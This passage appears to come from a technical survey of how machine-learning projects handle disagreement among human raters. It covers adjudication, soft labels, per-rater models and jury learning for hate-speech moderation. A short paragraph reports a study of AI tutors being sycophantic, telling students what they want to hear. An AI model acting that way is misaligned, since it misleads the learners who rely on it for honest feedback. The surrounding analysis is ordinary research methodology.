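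In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied discussion among specialists on a task where values play little part. Sleep technologists read recordings of brain waves and other signals, and assign each 30-second segment to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or REM sleep. In the study, 36 technologists in panels of three first labelled 10,349 segments independently, and disagreed on 4,543 of them (44%).

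The three panel members then took turns reviewing the disputed segments. They saw their colleagues' labels and reasons under pseudonyms. For each decision, they had to cite at least one of 36 guideline rules and indicate how far the segment met the rule's conditions. After all three had taken a turn, 1,667 disputes (37%) remained.

These disputes persisted mainly when panel members cited different features of the signal. If only some of them mentioned slow-wave activity, a pattern typical of deep sleep, the odds of the dispute remaining were about 170 times higher. Differences in work experience raised the odds by a factor of only 1.8. The slow-wave result is partly circular, because people who still want different labels will naturally cite different rules, but the team can still use it to find the parts of the guidelines that experts can't apply consistently.

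Differences in members' screen magnification made panels more likely to disagree initially, but they didn't predict which disagreements would remain after discussion.

Adjudication also changed the share of sleep classified as REM, which doctors use in diagnosis, by between −7.5% and +1.4%. The technologists trusted the adjudicated record more than their first attempt, though the study had no independent way to check whether it was more accurate.

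A disagreement that persists after discussion is therefore not necessarily about values. More than a third of these disputes remained unresolved despite detailed rules and three rounds of review, and the technologists had no obvious moral or political stake in whether a patient was in deep sleep.

Raters' own explanations help somewhat to distinguish between kinds of dispute. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), 316 crowd workers judged either whether a product review was sarcastic or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Groups of three workers, one of whom dissented, discussed the item by text chat. Each worker then privately chose one of the labels or "irresolvable".

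Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. When everyone in a group blamed taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. However, workers gave these explanations after the discussion, and some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. The researchers considered disputes about sarcasm more subjective than disputes about people and places, but they were not significantly harder to resolve.

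Discussion did more than make people conform. On the sentences with official answers, workers who discussed their disagreement became more accurate, while those who only looked again or saw the other votes did not. The comparison groups had only 24 and 26 workers, and the analysis excluded "irresolvable" answers, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. In groups split two to one, the original majority prevailed about half the time, counting unresolved cases as losses.

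Face-to-face meetings may put more pressure on a dissenter. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, three sleep technologists discussed 30 disputed segments in person. They reached unanimous decisions on all 30, although they could have declared a case irresolvable. The kappa between the final labels and the original majority vote was only 0.54, so the group often moved away from its first vote.

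One technologist's original labels agreed with the final ones no better than chance (kappa 0.02), although across the full 1,920 segments the same person had agreed with the majority about as well as the others had (0.84, against 0.87 and 0.83). The colleagues may have had better arguments, but in pilot meetings for the 36-person study, the researchers saw discussions favour the most dominant members and those who seemed most expert, so they later hid everyone's identity.

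### Language models as adjudicators

Recent projects use language models for some of this work. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) describes a system in which several models mark the opinions expressed in a text and a model then merges their answers. The adjudicating model can reread the text, whereas the voting rules used for comparison only count how many models marked each opinion.

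A language model may be least reliable on the items that need an adjudicator. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn of a conversation and agreed unanimously on about a quarter of the turns. A model making a two-way judgment scored 0.93 on those turns, 0.80 where the raters had only a majority, and 0.755 where they had only a plurality. If some of the disputed turns had no single right answer, the lower scores measure only how often the model sided with the larger group, although the paper treats the disagreement as a sign of difficulty.

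Validating a model against human raters can build in a preference for the majority's standards. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a large and a small group of raters with different standards. A model that followed the large group usually passed the paper's test, while one that followed the small group rarely did. The paper recommends other versions of the test for projects meant to represent each perspective. It also advises against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

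Language models can be more useful for finding items that people should examine. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had both people and OpenAI's language model GPT-5 check chatbot answers to medical questions for factual errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then adjudicated 834 sections of text, most of which had received conflicting judgments. In 389 of them, only GPT-5 had reported an error. The adjudicators confirmed many errors that the first raters had missed, but in about 21% of the adjudicated sections, the medical expert found an error and GPT-5 did not.

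The adjudicators also disagreed with each other. Two medical experts who examined the same section agreed on the verdict 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Even on medical facts, then, a different expert would have changed about one label in five. Alpha for the experts was only 0.05, because nearly all their verdicts were "error". Cecil and Freedman advise treating adjudication as another view of the data, not as the final truth.

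Adjudicating only the disputes can also leave shared mistakes untouched. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two language models judged whether an AI tutor had been sycophantic, meaning it had told a student what the student wanted to hear. The models disagreed on 530 cases, and after discussion the researchers labelled 520 of them sycophantic. This one-sided result suggests that one model applied a more lenient standard throughout, which clearer instructions might have corrected. The researchers also checked 100 cases on which the models had agreed, and overturned ten that both had judged not sycophantic.

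### The case for one written rule

A platform has to leave the gay man's caption up or take it down, and its users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts the same way. If each rater applied their own standard, the classifier's behaviour would depend on who labelled the training examples. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) and Röttger and colleagues both recommend prescriptive guidelines for a content moderation system. A chatbot developer that wants the same safety policy for every user has a similar reason to make its raters follow one rule.

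A written rule also makes somebody responsible. Röttger and colleagues point out that people can read, challenge and disagree with a prescriptive guideline. A gay user who objects to the sentence "slurs always count" can quote it and ask the company to change it. If the company had used majority voting among raters with private standards, he would have to work out from thousands of labels how the raters tended to treat reclaimed slurs, and nobody would have chosen that treatment or be responsible for defending it.

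This is a strong argument for prescriptive guidelines, but only if people can see them. Röttger and colleagues note that a whistleblower had to leak the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used in 2021. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that many research projects don't publish theirs either. Publishing the main document may not be enough, because adjudicators make further rules whenever they decide a case that the guidelines don't cover. If those rulings stay in a private log, they are as hard for an outsider to challenge as a hidden vote.

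### Keeping the dissent

A project can settle on one decision without recording everyone who disagrees with it as mistaken. The company in the example could store "offensive" as the policy label and keep "not offensive: reclaimed, used among friends" as the rater's own view. The adjudicator would mark the case as a value disagreement and reserve "error" for slips and misapplied rules. The classifier would still learn the company's policy from the policy label.

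The team has to ask separately whether the post breaks the rule and whether the rater personally finds it offensive. If the post does break the rule, a rater who answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second has applied the rule correctly while disagreeing with it. His accuracy score should depend only on the first answer. If he had answered "no" to both, the adjudicator would have reason to explain the rule again, but not to correct his opinion.

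*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they used for each item, information that labelling projects usually lose. This would help the company as well as the dissenter. If the company later exempted reclaimed slurs, it could find every post labelled under the old rule and recheck only those. The sleep technologists' forms show that raters can keep such records, at least if they are well-paid specialists with a fixed set of rules. One of those technologists agreed with the researchers that "truly subjective cases" should be recognised as such.

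The extra question takes time, and training can influence the answer. After months of applying the rule, the gay rater may report the company's view as his own, so the team should ask for personal views before it shows raters the guidelines. The answers won't represent the public, since the company chose its raters to apply a policy. Recording dissent won't help the man whose caption disappeared unless the people who wrote the policy regularly review the objections to each rule and explain publicly why they kept or changed it.

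## Soft labels and models of individual raters

A team that has kept its individual ratings can train on all of them without first reducing them to a single label. The simplest way is to use soft labels, such as 0.6 for "hateful" and 0.4 for "not hateful" after the three-to-two vote on the comment about religious teachers. For a pair of chatbot responses, the soft label would be the share of raters who preferred each one.

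During training, the classifier's penalty for an item is the cross-entropy between the raters' shares and its own probabilities:

L = −Σ p_k × log q_k, summed over the categories k

Here p_k is the share of raters who chose category k, and q_k is the probability the classifier gives it. With a hard label, one share is 1 and the others are 0, so the formula reduces to the −log q penalty from the first section. For the three-to-two split, if q is the probability of "hateful", the penalty is

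L = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

Its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6, where the penalty is lowest.

| Probability of "hateful" | Penalty with hard label | Penalty with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the hard label, the penalty keeps falling as the predicted probability approaches 1, but with the soft label, a prediction of 99% has almost three times the penalty of one that matches the raters' split. Even that best prediction has a penalty of 0.67, because the raters disagree.

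A team can train on soft labels without special software. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that picking one of an item's ratings at random in each pass through the data, and training on it as a hard label, gives the same penalty on average as training on the soft label. In their tests on photographs, this worked as well as soft labels when every rating was available. With only five ratings per photo it did slightly better, though they ran that comparison five times.

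### What soft labels improve

Soft labels mostly change how confident a classifier is, and have less effect on which category it ranks first. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of classifier on hard and soft labels for three tasks. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on natural language inference and barely changed it on politeness ratings and hard-to-classify photographs. The distance between the predicted probabilities and the share of raters who chose each category, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrank by 13%, 16% and 32% on the three tasks. The average reduction is about 20%, not the 32% the paper reports, which is the result for the photographs alone.

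Label smoothing also makes a classifier less confident, but it needs no extra ratings. It moves a fixed part of every hard label to the other categories. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared smoothing with soft labels on 3,113 inference items with 100 ratings each. The correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels and 0.49 with hard labels. None of the five strengths of smoothing tested raised the correlation above 0.49. Smoothing lowered confidence everywhere, including on items that hardly anyone disputed.

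Some of the benefit credited to soft labels may come from correcting bad labels, because collecting more ratings can change which category has the most votes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They collected about six ratings for each image of a handwritten digit, then trained some networks on the soft labels and others on majority labels from the same ratings. On images that had divided the raters, one network's accuracy was 69.8% with majority labels and 73.7% with soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues valued the better-matched probabilities on difficult images more than the gain in accuracy. Identifying digits involves no value judgments, so these results show that classifiers can learn from disagreement, whatever its cause.

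### What the shares leave out

A soft label of 0.6 from five raters doesn't show why two of them dissented. In the pool of 70% A raters and 30% B raters, 66% of ratings on a contested comment are "hateful". The same 66% would result if every rater held standard A and about a third of them misread a badly written comment. A classifier trained on either pool would learn the same probability.

Slips also distort the shares. In the two-standards pool, 70% of raters consider the contested comment hateful, but the soft label settles at 66% however many ratings the team collects. On a plain threat, which both standards count as hateful, it settles at 90%. The other 10% are slips, which a user could mistake for a dissenting minority.

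Asking raters how sure they are measures each rater's uncertainty rather than disagreement between raters. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) describes a method in which each rater gives a probability for every category, and the team averages them. Suppose five raters each think a comment is 60% likely to be hateful. If they had to choose one category, all five would pick "hateful" and the soft label would be 1. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.6, which is closer to what they think. But the average would also be 0.6 if three raters were certain the comment was hateful and two were certain it wasn't, so the team should also keep the separate answers to tell hesitation from disagreement.

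Soft labels are also coarse when there are few raters. With two categories, three raters can produce only four values: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If 66% of a population would call a comment hateful, three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous about a third of the time (0.66³ + 0.34³ ≈ 0.33), and the soft label will then be 0 or 1, just like a hard label. The standard error of the soft label is √(0.66 × 0.34 / n) for n raters, which is 27 percentage points for three raters, 15 for ten and 5 for a hundred.

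Singh and colleagues argue that when raters legitimately disagree, the distribution of their ratings is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. This could hold for the distribution across a whole population, but their politeness dataset has fewer than seven ratings per item, so the share of raters giving each rating is only an estimate of the population's share.

The number of ratings needed depends on their use. In *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017), soft labels from 15 or 20 ratings were close to those from the full set of about a thousand. Kohli trained classifiers on random subsets of the 100 ratings. About ten per item gave most of the improvement in matching the raters' shares, but the classifiers needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people. Kohli expects these numbers to differ for other tasks, and notes that most datasets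 have only three to five ratings per item.

Having few ratings per item does less harm if the training data contain many similar items. Suppose a dataset has hundreds of contested comments like the one about religious teachers, with three ratings each. The errors in their soft labels tend to cancel, and the total penalty is still lowest at a predicted probability of 0.66. Majority labels would push the classifier towards 0.73, because that is how often A's answer wins a vote of three. With 101 raters per comment, majority labels would push it almost to 1. A team with three ratings per item can still gain from training on soft labels, but three ratings are too few to check the predicted share for any single comment.

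### One output per rater

A soft label merges the raters' judgments before training, while a per-rater model predicts how each rater would label an item. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, give a reason to model raters separately that doesn't depend on fairness to minorities. Majority labels can be inconsistent even if each rater is consistent. When different people rate two similar sentences containing the same offensive phrase, the majority may call one hateful and the other not.

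In the two-standards pool, the majority of five raters chooses A's answer on 78% of contested comments. Two nearly identical contested comments rated by different groups of five will therefore get opposite majority labels about 34% of the time (2 × 0.78 × 0.22). A single rater who judged both would contradict herself only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The extra contradictions look like random noise in the majority labels used to train a classifier.

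Davani and colleagues' main model works in four steps:

1. A language model called BERT turns each text into a list of 768 numbers. This part, the encoder, is shared by all raters.
2. A small output layer for each rater turns those numbers into the probability that this rater would say "hateful".
3. Training adds up the penalties for the people who actually rated the text. Their ratings adjust the encoder for everyone, but each output layer learns only from its own rater.
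4. For a new text, every output predicts a rating, and the majority of these predictions becomes the final label.

They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 people had rated the posts for hate speech, about three per post. They also tried a separate model for each rater, and a simpler model with one output layer for all 18. The scores below are F1 scores against the majority label. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

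| Model | F1 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| Separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared encoder, one layer for all raters | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Shared encoder, one layer per rater | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Taking the vote only at the end gave slightly better majority predictions with little extra computation. Separate models for each rater did worst, probably because some raters had supplied too few ratings for training.

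The other six tasks came from a collection of Reddit posts in which 82 raters had marked emotions. The per-rater model did better than the majority-label model on joy and sadness but worse on anger, disgust, fear and surprise. After Davani and colleagues removed the 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 ratings each, the per-rater model did better on four of the six emotions. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Davani and colleagues describe the results as equal or better performance on all seven tasks, but only the hate speech result is a clear improvement.

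The spread of the predicted ratings was more useful. On Gab, it matched real disagreement better than the majority-label model's confidence did, and it was more than three times as large when the final label was wrong as when it was right. A platform could use it to choose which posts to send to human moderators. However, a simple model that Davani and colleagues trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well, so a team that only wants to find disputed posts doesn't need an output for every rater.

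The individual predictions matter more when a team wants to know who disagrees. In the two-standards pool, an ideal per-rater model would predict a 90% chance that an A rater labels the comment about religious teachers "hateful" and a 10% chance that a B rater does. A soft-label model would give only the overall 66%. A per-rater model can't predict when a particular rater will slip, because slips follow no pattern, but it can learn any steady habit, such as always missing sarcasm. It therefore helps separate slips from lasting differences, but it can't show which of those differences are about values.

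It also needs many ratings from each person. Fear, for instance, appears in only 1.6% of the emotion ratings on average, and some raters had no positive examples of an emotion. Frenda and colleagues survey alternatives that describe each rater by a few numbers, such as how far that person's earlier emotion ratings differed from the average. The model takes these numbers as input along with the text, so it doesn't need a separate output for someone who rated only a few items.

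### Grouping raters who agree

Teams can also pool the ratings of people who tend to agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on the items both have judged, then use a standard clustering method to form groups with high internal agreement. The number of groups, usually three, equals the smallest number of ratings on any item. They then treat each group's majority label as one rater's label. The method needs only the ratings and anonymous rater IDs, so teams can use it when they don't know raters' age, gender or politics.

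Belay and colleagues assembled 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Grouping raters made a difference in only 15 of them, because in the others each rater had judged every item and counted as a separate group. With a shared encoder and separate output layers, the grouped version scored higher than the individual version on 11 of the 15, and higher than the model trained on majority labels on all 15.

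The comparison with majority labels is weaker evidence for grouping than it appears, because some of the majority-label models had apparently learned almost nothing. The scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores. On Gab, the majority-label model scored 47.4 and the grouped model 73.6, but labeling every post "not hateful" would score about 47.5. The majority-label models for sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese (26.5) and Nigerian Pidgin (23.5) also did no better than always guessing the most common category. The Gab task can be learned from majority labels, since Davani and colleagues' majority-label model had an F1 of 57.3 on hateful posts, where a model that never flagged anything would score 0. The comparison with individual raters is better evidence for grouping, though it mainly shows that pooling helps when some people have rated very little.

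The groups may not correspond to standards either, since people who misread an instruction in the same way also agree with each other. The final vote counts each group once, whatever its size. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, the groups had three, three and five raters, so any two groups that agreed could outvote the third, by six raters to five or eight to three. A different number of groups could change the result. Belay and colleagues also scored every method against the original majority labels, so the scores can't show whether grouping represents minority views better.

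### Three models on HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues compared hard labels, soft labels and per-rater outputs on HateXplain, a dataset in which three raters label each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". They concluded that none of these approaches solves the problem. Raters disagreed on 950 test posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues see this as a sign that raters draw the line between offence and hate in different places.

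They support this with a statistical test, which found that disagreement was more common on posts labelled offensive (67.9%) than on those labelled hate speech (50.5%) or normal (35.5%). But it doesn't test whether splits between "hate speech" and "offensive" are more common than chance would produce. The 42.6% also means that on most disputed posts at least one rater had chosen "normal".

The words that raters highlighted as reasons for their labels are better evidence. On posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 73.1% of the rater pairs who chose different labels had an overlap of at least 30%, meaning that both raters highlighted at least 30% of the words that either did. The overlap was more than half for 58.2% of the pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Like the average overlap, this is evidence against careless reading, but it doesn't rule out mistakes.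 These figures also leave out posts where the disagreement involved "normal".

All three classifiers used BERT. The hard-label model was trained on majority labels, and the soft-label model on the share of raters who chose each label. The per-rater model had a separate output for each of the 106 people who had rated at least 50 training posts, and it averaged the probabilities from these outputs to make its final prediction.

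| Result on test posts | Hard labels | Soft labels | Per-rater outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, split between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labelled "hate speech" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labelled "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
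| Matched the outvoted rater on disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Confidence when wrong about "hate speech"/"offensive" splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The gap between agreed and disputed posts grew from 22 points with hard labels to 28 points with per-rater outputs. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training can't recover what majority voting discards, and that projects must change how they collect ratings.

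### Did the methods fail?

The conclusion depends on which answer counts as correct. Muhumuza and colleagues almost certainly scored accuracy against the majority label. They don't state this, but they sort disputed posts by a single final label and count matches with the outvoted rater separately. If two raters chose "offensive" and one chose "hate speech", a model that predicted "hate speech" would then count as wrong. A method that represented outvoted raters better could therefore score worse.

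The hard-label model matched the majority on 57.9% of disputed posts and the outvoted rater on 29.1%, and on the remaining 13% it gave an answer that no rater had chosen. The ratio of majority to minority matches is almost exactly two to one, the same as in the raters' votes. The paper's text gives the majority share as roughly 70%, which contradicts the 57.9% and seems to include the answers that no rater chose.

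A human would show a large gap too. A rater picked at random from each post's three would match the majority on every agreed post but on only two-thirds of the disputed ones, a gap of 33 points, which is wider than for any of the three models. Scoring against a divided vote lowers the score on disputed posts, so a lower score there isn't in itself a sign that a model has failed.

Soft labels were unlikely to raise this kind of accuracy, because they give the highest target to the same category as a hard label does. For a two-to-one vote, the soft label puts 0.67 on the majority's category and 0.33 on the other. Singh and colleagues also found little or no change in accuracy on two of their three tasks. A better test would compare the predicted probabilities with the share of raters who chose each category, although the comparison would be rough with three ratings per post.

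Averaging the per-rater outputs merges the raters again. In the two-standards pool, 70% of the outputs would give a contested comment a 0.9 probability of "hateful" and 30% would give it 0.1. The average is 0.66, the same as an ideal soft-label model would predict, and the final label is A's answer. The B outputs could predict their raters perfectly and still never change a label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure minority predictions. They attribute averaging to Davani and colleagues, who instead describe a majority vote among the outputs. That vote would also merge the raters.

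The model also includes 106 raters, but only three determined each label. Even a model that captured the whole two-standards pool perfectly and always gave A's answer would match a vote of three random raters on only 73% of contested comments.

This doesn't explain why the per-rater model was right on only 24.5% of disputed "offensive" posts. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that the outputs had learned individual boundaries that don't carry over to contested posts. A shortage of data is at least as plausible an explanation. The training set has 15,383 posts with three ratings each, so the 106 outputs had at most about 435 ratings each on average, while Davani and colleagues' Gab raters averaged about 4,800. Outputs trained on few ratings may over-predict the more common categories, and "offensive" was the least common of the three in the test set. Repeating the experiment with only the busiest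 raters would help decide between the two explanations.

The fall in average confidence from 0.71 to 0.65 to 0.50 is the most encouraging result for the alternatives, since all three models used the same posts and the alternatives were less confident when they contradicted the majority. But each model made different mistakes, so the three averages cover different sets of posts. Averaging 106 outputs also lowers confidence whenever the outputs differ, whether the differences reflect real disagreement between people or too little training. To find out which, the researchers would have to check whether confidence fell more on disputed posts than on agreed ones.

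The experiment therefore shows that neither soft labels nor averaged per-rater outputs helped a model predict the majority on disputed posts, but not that they failed to represent the outvoted raters. To test that, researchers need to compare the model's output for each rater with ratings by that person that the model hasn't seen. Davani and colleagues did this on Gab, where their main model reached an F1 of 63.2 on individual ratings. That score combines all 18 raters, so predictions could still be poor for those who dissent most.

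Muhumuza and colleagues' case for changing how projects collect ratings has merit even if the training methods work, because no loss function can recover unrecorded reasons or the views of people who were never hired as raters. They suggest hiring more raters from the communities that the posts attack, with fair pay, warnings and psychological support. They also suggest replacing the separate categories for hate and offence with a five-point scale of harm, which would let two people with slightly different thresholds record a small difference instead of opposite labels. But a platform that removes hateful posts would still have to choose a cut-off on the scale, just as the user of a per-rater model has to decide whose predicted ratings count.

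## Jury learning and the choice of whose judgments count

In jury learning, whoever deploys a classifier decides whose predicted ratings count by specifying the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Jury Learning* with comment moderation in mind. A moderator might learn from a soft label that 40% of raters would call a comment toxic. Gordon and colleagues wanted moderators to know who those raters are, since they may be the people the comment attacks.

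### How a predicted jury reaches a verdict

The raters come from a dataset of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan that Kumar and colleagues released in 2021. Five people scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also reported their race, gender, age, education, politics and how important religion was in their lives. Most rated only about 20 comments.

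The method has five steps:

1. The team trains one model to predict each rater's score for a comment. Its inputs are the text, the rater's ID and the rater's groups. As in a film recommender, ratings from similar people fill the gaps in one person's record.
2. The practitioner allots the seats, usually twelve. A seat can require one characteristic or several, such as a Black woman who is politically liberal.
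3. For a new comment, the system predicts every rater's score. It then fills the seats at random with raters who fit them, and repeats the draw many times (100 in the main test).
4. It averages the predicted scores within each jury, or takes a majority vote if the question is yes or no.
5. It reports the median of these averages as the verdict, together with each juror's predicted vote and the share of juries that came out the other way.

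In one example from the paper, eight of the twelve jurors vote "toxic", and 85% of the sampled juries reach that verdict. Taking the median keeps one unusual jury from deciding the outcome, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes about most jurors.

The jury's makeup can also depend on the comment. A practitioner could keep the makeup of six of the twelve seats constant and give the other six to women when a tweet contains "#metoo", or to Black raters when it contains "#blm".

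### Two, six or twelve seats

Suppose a comment mocks the headscarves that women of a minority religion wear. Nine in ten members of the religion would call it hateful, and one in ten other people would. If members hold k of the twelve seats, the expected share of "hateful" votes is

(0.9 × k + 0.1 × (12 − k)) / 12

With two seats this is (1.8 + 1.0) / 12, or 23%. Each further seat adds 0.8/12, or 6.7 percentage points.

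| Seats for the religion's members | Expected "hateful" share | Juries with a "hateful" majority | Tied juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 43% | 10% | 26% |
| 6 | 50% | 29% | 42% |
| 7 | 57% | 64% | 26% |
| 12 | 90% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Each person's opinion of the comment is the same in every row. The median jury votes "not hateful" when the religion's members hold five seats, is tied when they hold six, and votes "hateful" when they hold seven.

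Gordon and colleagues' interface can search for the smallest change in a jury's makeup that would reverse its verdict. For the jury with two members of the religion, that change is to give five more seats to members of the religion.

### How accurate the predicted votes are

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments it had not seen in training. They measured the average distance between the predicted and actual scores on the 0-to-4 scale.

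| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| One score per comment, the same for every rater | 0.90 |
| Text and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and the rater's ID | 0.61 |

Information about groups reduced the error by 0.09, and the rater ID reduced it by another 0.20. The full model's error also varied less across groups: it was 0.65 for Black raters, down from 1.12, and 0.60 for White raters, down from 0.87.

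Part of the improvement may reflect only how strict each rater is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same data in which adding or subtracting a constant for each rater made predictions far more accurate. The constant captures a rater's tendency to score high or low, but not which comments she finds worse than other people do.

Errors about individual jurors partly cancel in the jury's average. On 550 comments with ten raters each, the jury learning model missed the raters' average score by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Its error for a single rater was 0.61, so if its errors about the ten raters were independent, its error on their average should be nearer 0.61/√10, or about 0.19. The model therefore seems to make some of the same mistakes about several jurors, and drawing more juries won't remove those mistakes.

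### The juries that moderators composed

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to look at sample comments and then each fill a twelve-seat jury for an imaginary platform. The moderators could specify the jurors' race, gender and politics. Two misunderstood the "Other" option, which left 16 juries to analyse.

On average, 74% of a comment's raters in the original data were White. The moderators gave non-White raters about nine of the twelve jury seats, 2.9 times their share in the data, and gave non-binary raters 31.5 times their share. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments attacked.

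When Gordon and colleagues ran these juries on the test comments, an average of 13.6% of decisions differed from those of an ordinary classifier. They counted a comment as toxic if its score was at least 1. The 13.6% doesn't isolate the effect of who was on the jury, because the prediction method had also changed and some decisions might have flipped even with a jury that matched the original raters. The flipped comments were more divisive than the rest (46.4% of rater pairs disagreed about them, against 37.2%), but comments close to the cut-off would flip first under almost any change of model.

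Small groups may also have too few raters for the seats they receive. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, drew 5,002 raters from the same dataset, of whom 23 were non-binary. At that rate, the full pool would have about 80. The moderators gave non-binary jurors nearly two of the twelve seats on average, and the model would have to infer each rater's votes from about 20 ratings.

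### Predicting the ratings of the group a comment targets

A practitioner has to notice whom a comment attacks before giving that group more seats on the jury. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) automated this step in *When the Majority is Wrong*, because people may not recognize the target or may choose a jury that confirms their own opinion.

The system uses two language models. One reads the comment and names the group or groups it targets. The other predicts how individual members of those groups would score the comment, using a written description of each rater's demographics and answers to a short survey. For example, a description might say that the rater is a White woman aged 55 to 64 who has seen toxic comments and thinks they are often a problem.

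Fleisig and colleagues tested the system on Kumar and colleagues' data against a baseline that used only the text.

| What the system predicts | Baseline error | Error with descriptions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's score | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Variance among a comment's raters | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
| Score from one member of the targeted group | 0.89 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Average score from the targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |

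These gains help only if the system finds the right groups. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and got the list at least partly right for 81%, so it would consult the wrong people on about a fifth of comments.

Demographics alone and survey answers alone each reduced the error for individual raters to 0.79. The most useful single item was whether the rater thinks toxic comments are a problem (0.87), slightly ahead of race (0.88). A model given only gender did worse than the baseline (1.0). A question about online abuse is also less intrusive than one about sexual orientation.

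The improvement may depend less on group membership than it appears. Fewer than 9% of the distinct descriptions fitted more than one rater, so a full description nearly identifies one person. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment, so most test raters would also have appeared in training, and the model could have learned their individual habits. However, adding ID numbers made its predictions worse, perhaps because language models make poor use of a bare number.

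The paper's breakdown of error by group also needs checking before anyone uses it to fill jury seats. It gives errors above 1.24 for both liberal and politically independent raters. These groups make up most of the raters in the dataset, so the figures are hard to reconcile with an overall error of 0.69.

### The argument for a jury's verdict

The case for preferring a predicted jury to a majority vote has three premises:

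1. Judgments of a comment differ between groups, especially between the people it attacks and everyone else.
2. A model can predict well how a particular rater would judge it.
3. A practitioner can allot the seats fairly.

If all three hold, the people with the most at stake have a say in the verdict regardless of who signed up as a rater, which should make it more legitimate than the result of a vote. Coyne classes jury learning as an example of authority, in which votes count because of who cast them.

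### Group averages and individual people

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) treats a rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = baseline for the comment + shift for the rater's group + individual remainder

The first premise requires a sizeable group shift, and there is good evidence of one for comments about the group itself. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave the same comments to pools of raters grouped by self-described identity. Identity had a statistically significant effect on how raters judged comments that referred to these identities. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found a link between polarized ratings and raters' ethnicity in all but one of the toxicity and hate speech datasets it examined.

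Other studies give weaker evidence that rater demographics matter. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that gender had no significant influence on labels once the analysis accounted for differences between tweets and between raters. *Who and What?* (2026) found seven reliable effects on offensiveness ratings, five of them from features of the text. It also found that explicit hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) concludes that demographic information improves predictions only when the data are favourable, and warns against treating patterns in its two datasets as facts about social groups.

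A real difference between groups can still reveal little about any one member. The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behaviour from the group's average. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men would call a comment hateful. Someone who guessed a rater's answer from gender alone would be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Raising women's seats from two to all twelve would increase the expected share of "hateful" votes only from 47% to 55%, so the verdict would depend mostly on which women and men the system drew.

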